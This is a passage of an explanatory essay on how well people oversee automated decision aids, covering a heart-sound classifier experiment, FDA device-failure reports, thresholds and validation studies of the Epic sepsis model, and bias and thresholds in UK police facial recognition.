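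According to the methods section, each block "contained the same ten trials", which most likely means that every participant heard the same ten recordings in a given block, in shuffled order, not that the recordings were repeated in later blocks. Each block's results therefore depend on ten particular recordings. If the later recordings were harder, accuracy would have fallen regardless of how the AI performed. The researchers piloted the recordings to make the blocks similarly difficult, and the steady unaided scores suggest that they succeeded.

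Participants also all saw the blocks in the same order, and no comparison group worked with an AI that stayed at 90%. Tiredness could therefore explain some of the lost confidence. It explains the lost accuracy poorly, because participants' unaided accuracy held steady to the end.

The last block is the least realistic part of the experiment, because a classifier that is wrong every time must still be able to tell normal sounds from abnormal ones. A more likely fault might leave it always answering "normal". It would then have been right half the time in this experiment, and it would be right 95% of the time in a clinic where 5% of patients had a murmur. Physicians would disagree with it far less often, so they would presumably find this fault harder to notice than the one they mostly missed here. But it would also mislead them about fewer patients, so the fall to 58% is probably a poor guide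 to how much a real fault would reduce accuracy.

The researchers changed two things at once in that block, so they can't say how much of the result came from the AI's errors and how much from the mismatched pictures. Participants also had no patient in front of them, or vital signs or other clinical information, which might have exposed some errors. But they had quiet surroundings and plenty of time, which physicians on a ward often lack.

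### Did the oversight succeed?

Schlicker and colleagues propose that oversight may count as successful if the physician and the AI together are either more accurate than the AI alone or no less accurate than the physician alone.

The physicians never outperformed both the AI and the unaided baseline in the same block. In the first block, they scored 81% with an AI that was right 90% of the time, so they would have done better by accepting every recommendation. *Leaving money on the table* describes a similar pattern among 127 people using a diagnostic aid, whose performance fell furthest short of the best possible when the aid was most reliable. In the other three blocks, the physicians beat the AI but scored below the unaided baseline, so they would have done better without the AI.

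Outperforming only the AI or only unaided physicians is a weak standard. The physicians beat the AI by 58 points in the last block, when it was most harmful, because it was never right and almost anyone could have outperformed it. A team could also outperform unaided physicians while losing most of the benefit of an excellent classifier.

The unaided baseline also comes from the 24 people in the cognitive-forcing group, so applying it to everyone assumes that the other group would have done about as well unaided. A hospital would seldom have such a baseline and would also need confirmed diagnoses.

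### How large a decline people notice

Nobody had told the physicians to watch for a decline. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, analysed how people perform when they are given that task. Their 60 participants inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an automated aid. In each of 12 scenarios, a training phase of at least 60 trials showed them how reliable the aid was. They then completed 100 more trials, in which they checked individual outputs and pressed a "Failure" button if they thought the aid had become less reliable. Its accuracy started at 75% or 90% and then stayed the same or dropped by 5 or 10 percentage points.

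Tan and colleagues estimated how large a drop was needed for half of the participants to have reported a failure. After 40 trials, it was about 10 points for both kinds of aid. After 100 trials, it was 2.5 points for the aid that started at 75% and 4.6 points for the one that started at 90%. The estimates for 20 trials, 16 to 18 points, are well outside the range the experiment tested.

Participants were also quicker to raise false alarms about the less reliable aid, so its lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that people watch a mediocre system more closely. According to the fitted model, a typical participant had a 31% chance of reporting a failure within 100 trials when the 75% aid hadn't changed, compared with 9% for the 90% aid. Tan and colleagues think that a good early record makes people more likely to dismiss errors as random. People are sometimes right to do so. An aid that is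 90% accurate makes about ten errors in 100 trials, give or take three by chance, so a 5-point drop would be hard to spot even for someone who counted perfectly.

These participants did fairly well. According to the model, more than 90% of them would report a 10-point drop within 100 trials, whereas most of the physicians didn't mention a fall from 90% to zero. The tasks were very different, and a scratch is probably easier to verify than a murmur. But the contrast suggests that people detect degradation much better when it is explicitly their job, they have a clear baseline, and they can check the answers. A physician using a classifier on a ward may have none of these advantages.

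### Faulty input in adverse-event reports

The main public record of medical device failures in the United States is the Food and Drug Administration's MAUDE database. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could lead to either if they happened again. Between January 2015 and October 2021, the database received at least 266 reports about 25 devices that use machine learning. In 218 of these reports (82%), the main problem was in getting data into the device. Errors by the algorithm itself accounted for only 25 reports.

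In 203 of the 218 reports, the device captured no data at all. Scans stopped halfway, for example, or parts of the machine broke or moved unexpectedly. One model of mammography machine accounted for most of these reports. Such failures are at least obvious, as Bainbridge recommended. Only 15 reports, or 6% of the total, described problems much closer to silent degradation, where data reached the device but was wrong, such as images with artefacts or suspiciously high blood-oxygen readings.

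User mistakes were rare, accounting for 18 reports, but 56% of those reports involved harm to a patient, compared with 13% of reports about device problems. Some of these mistakes also spoiled the input. In one case, a user had used their own settings on a cardiac ultrasound machine instead of the manufacturer's, and the scan failed to show a leaking heart valve. The patient later died, though nobody knows how much the delay in treatment contributed.

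Later analyses differ on which problems are most common. In *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify more than 1,800 reports filed up to July 2025. The most frequent problem was an incorrect or imprecise result. Manufacturers' codes put poor image quality second, but many of those reports described a failing ultrasound probe, so the language model tended to code them as defective components. When the two sets of codes differed, human reviewers preferred the language model's about three-quarters of the time.

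Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* that manufacturers had recalled 43 of 903 AI-enabled devices. The most common problems were with usage (12 devices), software (11) and output (10). The recall rate was 12% for products that combined software with hardware and 2% for software alone. Hardware adds sensors and moving parts that can fail, but its failures are also easier to see.

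These counts cannot show how often medical AI fails. Babic and colleagues found that fewer than five products accounted for over 98% of the 943 reports they examined, so one manufacturer's diligent reporting can greatly change the totals. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found reports for only 5% of the devices it covered. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) reviewed 429 reports and classified 25% as potentially related to AI, while another 35% contained too little information to tell.

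Silent degradation is especially likely to go unreported, because somebody has to notice a fault before they can report it. Babic and colleagues add that a gradual loss of accuracy may not be visible in any single case. If a device gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, the device may be working perfectly, since one in five such predictions should be wrong. If it gives the same 80% to 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, something is clearly wrong. A physician who sees only a few of those patients has no malfunction to report. Schlicker and colleagues therefore suggest that hospitals and developers, who can track results across many patients, are better placed to detect such faults.

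## Hospital sepsis alerts: the effect of the alarm threshold

The Epic Sepsis Model is one system that hospitals have checked in this way, across thousands of patients. It comes with the electronic health record software that Epic Systems sells to hospitals. Epic released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. More than 1.7 million Americans develop it each year, and at least 350,000 adults with sepsis die in hospital or go into hospice care (Halamka and Cerrato, *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now*, 2022). Early antibiotics and fluids improve a patient's chances, so a prediction model is useful mainly when it prompts clinicians to start treatment earlier than they otherwise would have.

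### How the model scores a patient

The original version is a logistic regression. It multiplies each item from the patient's record, such as age, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results and medication, by a fixed weight, then adds up the results and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. The software recalculates the score every 15 or 20 minutes, so a patient who stays four days gets roughly 290 to 380 scores, and a single one above the threshold is enough to trigger an alert.

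Each hospital chooses its own threshold and can set different ones for different wards. Epic suggested a score between 5 and 8, and Michigan Medicine's operations committee chose 6 (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*). A hospital that Aquino profiled in CAP Today, a magazine for pathologists, used 6 in the emergency department and 8 in inpatient rooms. Clinicians there were to respond to the pop-up alert by opening a set of sepsis orders, or by recording that the symptoms didn't fit, that the patient needed further assessment or that treatment had already begun. They responded to only about 50–60% of alerts within 30 minutes.

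### The validation at Michigan

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine, of which 2,552 (6.6%) involved sepsis. It measured the model's performance by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The model's AUROC was 0.63. Epic's documentation had claimed 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

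According to the summary in Patient Safety Solutions' *EPIC Sepsis Prediction Tool Falls Short* (2021), the model had a sensitivity of 33%, a specificity of 83% and a positive predictive value of 12% at a threshold of 6. In every 1,000 hospitalisations, it would flag 181 patients, of whom 22 would have sepsis, and miss another 44 patients with sepsis.

Counting all 22 correct alerts overstates the benefit, because clinicians were already treating most of those patients. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, or about five per 1,000 hospitalisations. Staff would therefore have to check about 38 flagged patients for each one whose treatment the model might have brought forward. At two minutes per check, this would take a little over an hour, which could still be worthwhile if it saved a life. But the calculation assumes no alarm fatigue and only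 one alert per patient. If clinicians instead re-examined patients every time the score exceeded 6, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, they would need 109 evaluations to find one case.

### Alerts that arrive after the doctor has acted

Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 2 pm and orders antibiotics. The original model uses antibiotics as an input, so the order raises the patient's score, which crosses the threshold at 2:30. At 2:55 the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. A conventional validation would count this as a correct prediction 25 minutes in advance, although the doctor had acted half an hour before the alert.

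Kamran and colleagues tested how much of the model's accuracy came from cases like this. They studied 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, 4.9% of them with sepsis. They treated orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or lactate tests as signs that clinicians might have recognised the condition. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians placed at least one such order before the patient met the formal criteria. The researchers then recalculated the model's accuracy using only scores from before certain points.

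| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and before any such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

On the strictest test, the share of alerts that were correct was about the same as the share of all patients who developed sepsis, which is the result a hospital would expect from flagging patients at random.

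Copying the doctors explains only part of the decline in the model's performance. The researchers also built a basic model that ignored clinicians' orders, and the same restriction lowered its AUROC from 0.60 to 0.51, compared with a fall from 0.62 to 0.47 for Epic's model. Much of the decline therefore probably came from having less information early in a hospital stay. A lactate test was also the first order in 47% of sepsis cases, and a doctor can order one without being convinced that the patient has sepsis. When the researchers counted only orders for antibiotics or fluids as recognition, the AUROC rose to 0.55, which is still poor.

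If a patient's score climbs as they get sicker, a higher threshold produces later alerts as well as fewer of them. PcMED Project's *How Does a New Sepsis Prediction Model Compare* summarises a 2023 comparison in which a prediction model with a threshold of 8 had better balanced accuracy than older checklists. But the model became positive a median of 68 minutes after the study's reference time, compared with seven minutes for one of the simplest checklists.

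An alert that comes before the formal onset of sepsis may still be late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and, on average, recommended starting antibiotics seven hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, the current international definition. Clinicians may spot sepsis sooner in a tidy case description than on a busy ward, but the result suggests that a model trained to predict formal onset is predicting the wrong moment.

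### A fixed threshold when the patients changed

COVID-19 changed the mix of patients in hospitals, which can change how many alerts a fixed threshold produces. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the alerts the Epic model generated at a threshold of 6, with at most one alert per patient per day.

The model's daily alerts rose 43%, from 953 three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases to 1,363 three weeks after. Over the same period, the number of patients fell 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, and the share of patients the model flagged rose from 9% to 21%.

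The researchers note that hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, which left a sicker group of patients and explains why a larger proportion set off alerts. But the total number of alerts also rose, and removing healthy patients can't create new alerts, so more patients must have been crossing the threshold. The proportion of patients flagged generally rose at larger hospitals, while the pattern at smaller ones was mixed.

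The study didn't measure whether the additional alerts were correct. If sepsis was more common among the remaining patients, the share of correct alerts might have gone up. Even accurate alerts can overwhelm a ward with no spare staff. Many hospitals had also designed their response around bacterial sepsis, which may need different treatment from severe COVID-19. Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported too many. Raising the threshold would have reduced the workload without stopping all alerts, but the system would have missed more cases than at the old threshold.

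Differences between hospitals can have similar effects. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals, in which the model performed worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. The researchers suggested that sepsis may be harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients.

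### Epic's reply

Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic objected to the 2021 validation because it used a "hypothetical" configuration. Epic said a threshold of 6 would suit a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, while attending physicians and nurses should have a higher threshold with fewer false positives. It added that each health system has to tune the threshold for its own users, and that the model would probably have found the 183 patients "who otherwise might have been missed".

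Epic is right that different users need different thresholds, and the 183 patients matter. But a threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range, and Michigan used it for its real alerts. A higher threshold would also have missed more sepsis cases, and the model already missed two-thirds of them. Changing the threshold can't improve the AUROC, which depends only on how the model ranks patients.

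Epic and the Michigan researchers also defined sepsis differently. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition relied on billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. Hospitals assign billing codes after the event, so the codes are a poor guide to when sepsis began.

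Some evidence suggests that the original model helped patients despite its weaknesses. Epic said that a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina associated the system with a 4% reduction in sepsis mortality, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. But Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and colleagues that found no improvement in how quickly patients with sepsis received antibiotics. Lower mortality is also hard to attribute to the model itself, because hospitals often introduce a model along with training and new procedures that could reduce deaths without it.

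### The revised model

Epic released a second version in August 2022. It replaced the logistic regression with gradient-boosted trees, a method that combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Epic also adopted the Sepsis-3 definition, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reported that Epic began recommending that hospitals train the model on their own data before using it.

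*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested locally tuned versions of the updated model on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. The AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original model on the same patients. With only the scores from before clinicians had ordered antibiotics, lactate tests or cultures, the updated model's AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90. For the patients it correctly flagged, the median alert came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first of those orders. The finding that the original model was useless before clinicians recognised sepsis therefore doesn't apply to the updated model at these hospitals.

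False alerts remain a burden. To compare the sites, the researchers set each one's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. The table shows their results for two sites, converted to rates per 1,000 hospitalisations or emergency visits, alongside the 2021 figures for the original model.

| | Original model, Michigan | Revised model, Michigan | Revised model, MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
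|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 6 | 14 | 35 |
| Patients with sepsis | 66 | 41 | 18 |
| Patients flagged | 181 | about 190 | about 50 |
| Correctly flagged | 22 | 25 | 11 |
| Missed cases | 44 | 16 | 7 |

The first two columns aren't directly comparable because the two studies defined sepsis differently and included different patients. The 2026 study also left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour without a blood count, since the model isn't reliable for them. This removed 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases. If those patients are counted, the revised model gave a usable warning in only about 42% of Michigan's cases at this threshold.

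The difference between the last two columns shows why a hospital can't copy another's threshold. Epic recommended 25 as a starting point for evaluating the new model. At Michigan, that threshold would catch fewer than 60% of cases. At MetroHealth, it would catch more than 60% but produce more false alerts than a threshold of 35.

In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the version without local tuning at three hospitals near Boston. It ran silently, so its scores couldn't influence clinicians. When the researchers judged each patient by their highest score, the AUROC was 0.86, with about six false alerts for every true one. When they judged the scores hour by hour, checking whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

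The hourly figure is closer to what staff experience, since they respond to individual alerts during a patient's stay. It may also be lower because most sepsis in this study occurred within 12 hours of arrival, and alerts were most frequent in the first two hours. A model can therefore score better in an analysis of whole stays partly by giving new arrivals high scores, but not in an hourly comparison. The 2026 multicentre study also evaluated individual scores and found higher AUROCs, of 0.75 to 0.85 over a 12-hour window, but similarly low positive predictive values of 3–5%.

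To reduce the burden, many hospitals mute further alerts for some hours after the first. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUROC fell to 0.53, close to chance. They suggest that an early false alarm can mute a later, correct one while the patient is deteriorating. Part of the drop may be an artefact if the analysis counted the muted hours as predictions of no sepsis, even though staff had already received a warning. The result is still a reason to test the muting rule along with the model.

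More than 100 health care organisations were still using the original model in August 2025, so the older criticisms remain relevant to their patients. The revised model still produces many false alerts, and its performance varies between hospitals. The 2026 validation may also be biased in the model's favour. Its definition of sepsis required cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that prompted a doctor to order both could help make its own prediction count as correct. Sepsis rates didn't change noticeably after the hospitals switched models, which suggests that this effect was small. The study didn't test whether the revised model saves lives.

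### TREWS: when clinicians answer the alert

More direct evidence about patients' outcomes comes from a 2022 prospective study of the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University. Adams, Henry and colleagues studied 590,736 patients at five hospitals, focusing on 6,877 with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. In-hospital mortality, adjusted for the patients' condition, was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did.

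A companion study by the same group found that TREWS flagged 82% of sepsis cases. Clinicians evaluated 89% of its alerts and confirmed 38% of those they evaluated. Patients with sepsis whose alerts were confirmed within three hours had their first antibiotic order about 1.85 hours sooner than those whose alerts were not.

These studies compared patients whose alerts received a prompt response with patients whose alerts didn't. They didn't randomly assign some patients to have no alerts, so they can't show how many deaths TREWS prevented. Clinicians may have responded faster when sepsis was easier to recognise or when the ward was quieter, and either could also have led to better care. The adjustment for severity reduces this problem but can't rule it out.

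Unlike the original Epic model, TREWS flagged many patients early enough for the alert to change their treatment, and clinicians routinely recorded a judgement on its alerts. These two differences probably reinforce each other, since staff have more reason to answer alerts that are often right and give them new information. If a hospital copied only the response procedure and kept a model that was wrong about seven in eight flagged patients, its clinicians might gradually stop responding.

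In May 2026 Bayesian Health, a company with origins at Johns Hopkins, announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared its sepsis-flagging device (STAT, *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn't predict victory*). Hospitals that buy it will still have to decide who receives the alerts and whether those people have time to act on them. In AJMC's *Using AI to Improve Sepsis-Related Outcomes*, a critical care physician argues that staff should help work out where in their routine a warning would be useful.

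## Police face search in the United Kingdom: who sets the match threshold

British police forces share one match threshold when they search for a face in the Police National Database (PND), whereas each hospital that uses Epic's sepsis model chooses its own. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), through which chief constables coordinate policy, raised the police threshold in autumn 2024 because tests had shown that the software wrongly picked out Black and Asian people, and women, much more often than white men. Within weeks, the NPCC lowered it because forces were getting fewer leads.

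### How a search works

The PND pools records from every police force in the UK and several national agencies. Its face search covers about 19 million custody photographs, which police take when they detain someone, and forces run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the software. Police call these searches retrospective facial recognition because they run them after the event.

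An officer submits a "probe image" of an unknown person, often a still from CCTV or a phone. The software, made by Cognitec, scores each custody photograph for similarity to the probe. It discards photographs that score below the threshold and returns the highest-scoring of the rest, up to a set number, as a candidate list. A trained operator compares the candidates with the probe by eye. If one seems to match, the operator passes it to an investigating officer, who checks it again and is supposed to look for other evidence. Under police rules, the match is intelligence, not evidence of identity.

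The threshold allows a search to return no candidates. Without one, the software would always return a full list, even if the person in the probe image had never been in custody.

### What the tests found at each setting

The main evidence on the Cognitec software is *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), which reports a test that the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, ran for the Home Office. The researchers used photographs of 401 volunteers, recruited from acting agencies and the police cadets, along with about 180,000 custody images divided equally between Asian, Black and white men and women. They ran 3,513 searches with a photograph of the volunteer in the database, to measure how often the software finds the right person, and 3,914 without one, to measure how often it returns somebody when it should return nobody.

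With no threshold, the correct photograph came first in all but three of the 3,513 searches, so the software is very good at ranking faces. Its scores are less useful for deciding when nobody matches.

| Ethnicity of the person in the probe | Wrongly returned someone, threshold 0.8 | Wrongly returned someone, threshold 0.9 | Found the right person, threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 0% | 91% |
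| Asian | 4.0% | 0% | 98% |
| Black | 5.5% | 0% | 87% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the false match rate was also higher for women (3.8%) than for men (1.5%), and the gap was widest among Black people, at 9.9% for women and 0.4% for men. At 0.9, there were no false matches, but the software missed 8% of true matches overall. It missed Black people more often than white or Asian people, though this disparity was smaller than the one in false matches at 0.8.

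These two kinds of error affect different people. As the National Physical Laboratory points out, a false match affects someone whose custody photograph is in the database, and who may become a suspect, rather than the unknown person in the probe image. A miss benefits the person in the probe image but harms the investigation and perhaps the victim.

The test probably understates how often false matches occur in practice, because the PND is about 100 times larger than the test database and so contains many more potential lookalikes. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), a later test of another company's software, uses the rule that small false-match rates grow in proportion to the number of photographs. By that rule, the 0.04% rate for white people would become about 4%. The rate for Black women is too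 high for simple multiplication, but nearly every search for a Black woman who wasn't in the database would return at least one wrong person. These estimates are rough because a sixth of the test photographs showed Black women, probably a much larger share than in the PND, and because many PND photographs may be repeats of the same people.

Similarly, the absence of false matches at 0.9 doesn't show that there would be none in the PND at that threshold. Zero errors in 3,914 searches is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.08%, which could mean 8% in a database the size of the PND.

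The test photographs were mostly sharp and well posed, whereas a CCTV still may be blurred or taken from above. The right person tends to score lower on a poor image, so a threshold of 0.9 would probably miss more than 8% of true matches in real investigations.

### The threshold goes up and comes down again

The Home Office had some warning of the problem. The PND's face search received a new algorithm in 2021, and Home Office tests the next year found seven times as many correct matches, but also more false positives for women than for men and differences between racial groups. Wilding and Boffey report this history in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, a joint investigation by Liberty Investigates and the Guardian. The Home Office later told a parliamentary committee that in October 2023 the policing minister had written to every chief constable, urging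 them to double the number of PND face searches. The laboratory was still testing the software at the time.

According to NPCC documents that Wilding and Boffey saw, police chiefs learned of the laboratory's results in September 2024. The NPCC then ordered a higher threshold and reversed the decision the following month. His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services (HMICFRS), which published an inspection of retrospective search in November 2026, gives slightly different dates. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* reports that, according to HMICFRS, the NPCC told chief constables about the increase in November 2024 and lowered the threshold later that month.

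The documents show that the higher threshold cut the share of searches producing a potential match from 56% to 14%. The NPCC accepted that the change greatly reduced bias by race, age and sex, but wrote that it had a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". Forces complained that a tactic that used to work now "returned results of limited benefit".

The Home Office has defended the system mainly by saying that people check its results. It says the algorithm makes no decisions, a trained user and an investigating officer look at every potential match, and these checks reduce the risk of investigating the wrong person. It described the bias as arising "in a limited set of circumstances", bought a replacement algorithm, and said police had reissued training and guidance. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, told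 Wilding and Boffey that the reversal raises the question of whether the technology is useful only if users accept racial and gender bias.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, had no part in the decision because nobody had told it about the bias. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO said it had learned of the bias only the week before, more than a year after police chiefs did, and called this disappointing.

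The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell Wilding and Boffey what the threshold now is. According to the Home Office summary, the chance of returning a true match was over 99% at the police's operational setting. In the same tests, it was only 92% at a threshold of 0.9, so the police setting must have been lower than that.

### What the lost leads were worth

At 25,000 searches a month, a fall from 56% to 14% would reduce the number of searches that return at least one potential match from 14,000 to 3,500. A potential match is any photograph that scores above the threshold, whether or not it shows the right person, so this fall does not necessarily mean that the tool would lose three-quarters of its value.

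If the higher setting still found 92% of true matches, as 0.9 did in the laboratory, the right person was in the database in at most about 15% of searches, because only 14% returned anyone. Raising the threshold would have lost a true match in roughly one search in 100, and the other 41 points of the fall would have come from searches that had returned only strangers. The real loss could have been several times larger with poor CCTV images. HMICFRS found that both false positives and successful matches fell.

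Police could settle the question by recording how many candidates were correct, but inspectors found that forces often lacked the information to judge how well their searches worked. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* gives a partial count for Scotland, with 81 positive matches in 4,006 searches (2%) across the PND and a national database of child abuse images. Scottish searches may differ from those elsewhere, but if the rate is close to typical, most of the 56% were false leads.

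Even a small share of correct leads can matter. The Home Office's letter to the committee describes a man who followed a woman off a bus and attacked her. Police ran a face search on his CCTV image and arrested him within 48 hours, and a court jailed him for life. In the year to March 2025, the Metropolitan Police identified 10,431 people from images of unknown suspects, 2,126 of them through software, according to the New Statesman's *Who polices policing AI?* (2026). Mike Neville, a former detective who founded the force's unit of officers with exceptional memories for faces, asks why police are spending money on technology instead of staff when people still make 80% of the identifications. The figures don't show how many of the 2,126 people his former colleagues would have recognised anyway.

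A low threshold is reasonable if operators and investigators reliably reject wrong candidates, because rejecting one takes an operator a few minutes, whereas a missed match may leave a dangerous person free. When they fail to reject a wrong candidate, the people harmed are disproportionately Black, Asian or female.

### What human review caught and missed

Wrong candidates are hard to reject because the software searches millions of faces for those most like the probe, so even a wrong candidate will often look very similar. A second reviewer sees the same two pictures and may make the same mistake, so the two reviews are not independent evidence, just as the Tornado's missile symbol and missing IFF reply were not. An independent check needs other evidence, such as a witness, phone records or an alibi.

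Inspectors found that investigators did not always make such checks before acting. Experienced investigators generally understood that they had to corroborate a match, but less experienced ones, who were more likely to request searches, often didn't. HMICFRS found a small number of cases in which officers relied too heavily on the software, "which led to inappropriate investigative action", as quoted in LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*.

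The Home Office published a survey of 779 PND users at the same time. Nearly two-thirds could not recall any training on facial recognition in the past year. About a third wrongly thought that a match meets the legal requirement for evidence of identification, or were unsure. Only 13% of eligible users took part, so the figures may not represent the rest. They still cast doubt on the Home Office's reliance on training as the main protection against a biased algorithm.

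Human review seems to remove most errors. Forces make more than 300,000 search requests a year, and if around half return candidates, operators see wrong faces constantly. Yet according to the NPCC documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from PND face searches as of November 2025. Even if forces had overlooked many such arrests, operators and investigators must have rejected the great majority of false candidates.

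However, reported arrests are a weak measure. They leave out people whom police questioned and released, and forces can't report mistakes they don't look for. The rules require each force to audit 1% of its search records. Of the 43 forces in England and Wales, only 12 had met this requirement. Seven had no auditor, two had auditors without access to the PND, and 22 sent in incomplete information or none. HMICFRS could not establish with certainty whether the algorithm's bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests.

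At least one wrong match has led to an arrest. Police arrested Alvi Choudhury at his home in Southampton after facial recognition software matched him to CCTV footage of a burglary in Milton Keynes, about 100 miles away. He said he had never been to the city. Big Brother Watch, a group that campaigns against surveillance, says police held him for nine hours. It also says a roofer in Harlesden, north-west London, had to go to court after a wrong match.

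By the Home Office's description, an operator and an investigator should both have compared Choudhury's face with the footage, and somebody should have looked for other evidence before the arrest. Choudhury lived 100 miles from the burglary, which was a reason to check first, though not proof of innocence. The New Statesman attributes the match to Thames Valley Police's software, and some forces search local databases as well as the PND, so the national threshold may have played no part. The review would have failed in much the same way whether or not it did.

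HMICFRS also found custody photographs in the search database that police should by law have deleted. Keeping them puts the people pictured at risk of false matches and makes every search slightly more likely to return a stranger.

### Essex: a threshold from another supplier's tests

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist, and an alert can lead officers to stop someone immediately. A false match can therefore lead them to stop the wrong passer-by. Shaun Thompson, a campaigner against knife crime, says that Metropolitan Police officers detained him for half an hour after such a match, until he had proved who he was.

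Essex Police said it would set the threshold for its live facial recognition system "at 0.6 or above" so that false positives would be similar across demographic groups. Big Brother Watch objected that the figure came from tests of a different product (Biometric Update, *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*). Essex uses software from Corsight, but the National Physical Laboratory had tested software from NEC, which the Metropolitan and South Wales forces use (Mansfield, 2023, *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*).

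A police force can't simply reuse one algorithm's threshold with another, because each developer chooses its own scale for similarity scores. A score is not the probability that two pictures show the same person. Suppose algorithm B calculates the same score as algorithm A and then squares it. Both rank every face in the same order, but a pair that scores 0.6 on A scores 0.36 on B. A pair would need about 0.77 on A to reach 0.6 on B, so a force that copied A's threshold of 0.6 to B would miss every true match that A scores between 0.6 and 0.77.

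Algorithms are also trained on different pictures and mix up different people, so no formula for converting thresholds between them can guarantee that a setting that is fair on one is fair on another. At a threshold of 0.8, Cognitec's software already returned wrong people in 5.5% of searches for Black people. If a threshold of 0.6 were copied to it, that rate could rise but not fall, because lowering a threshold never removes a candidate.

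Corsight's scores use another scale. In tests with a watchlist of 18,000 photographs, the National Physical Laboratory found Corsight's software equitable at thresholds of 55 and 63, but not at 50. If Essex had read 0.6 as 60, its threshold would have been safe by chance. The laboratory published those results in March 2026, after Essex had carried out 77 deployments.

The laboratory found that, at a threshold of 55, the software recognised 89% of people on the watchlist and gave a false alert for one in 5,700 people who were not on it. In 2025, University of Cambridge researchers tested the Essex system at the same threshold, with paid actors on the watchlist. It identified only 50.7% of the actors, and false alerts were again extremely rare.

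The gap between 89% and 50.7% shows that even a threshold set for the right product needs local testing, as with the sepsis scores that meant different things at different hospitals. The laboratory had replayed video from London streets on bright summer days, and the detection rate still varied from 84% to 93% depending on the place and date. Camera positions, light and crowding in Essex may explain part of the remaining gap. The two tests may also have used different versions of the software, since Essex later asked its supplier for an update.

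Essex had earlier reported a single false alert in more than 383,000 match attempts. A system can achieve such a record partly by issuing few alerts, and the Cambridge result indicates that this one missed about half of the people it was meant to find.

The trial found that the system identified men more often than women, and Black participants more often than those from other ethnic groups. Essex Police stopped its deployments after August 2025. It said it did so because of this early finding of possible bias, and that criticism of its impact assessment was not directly related. A second study found no statistically relevant bias. In March 2026 the force said it had revised its procedures and was confident it could resume deployments.

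### The replacement algorithm and the proposed law

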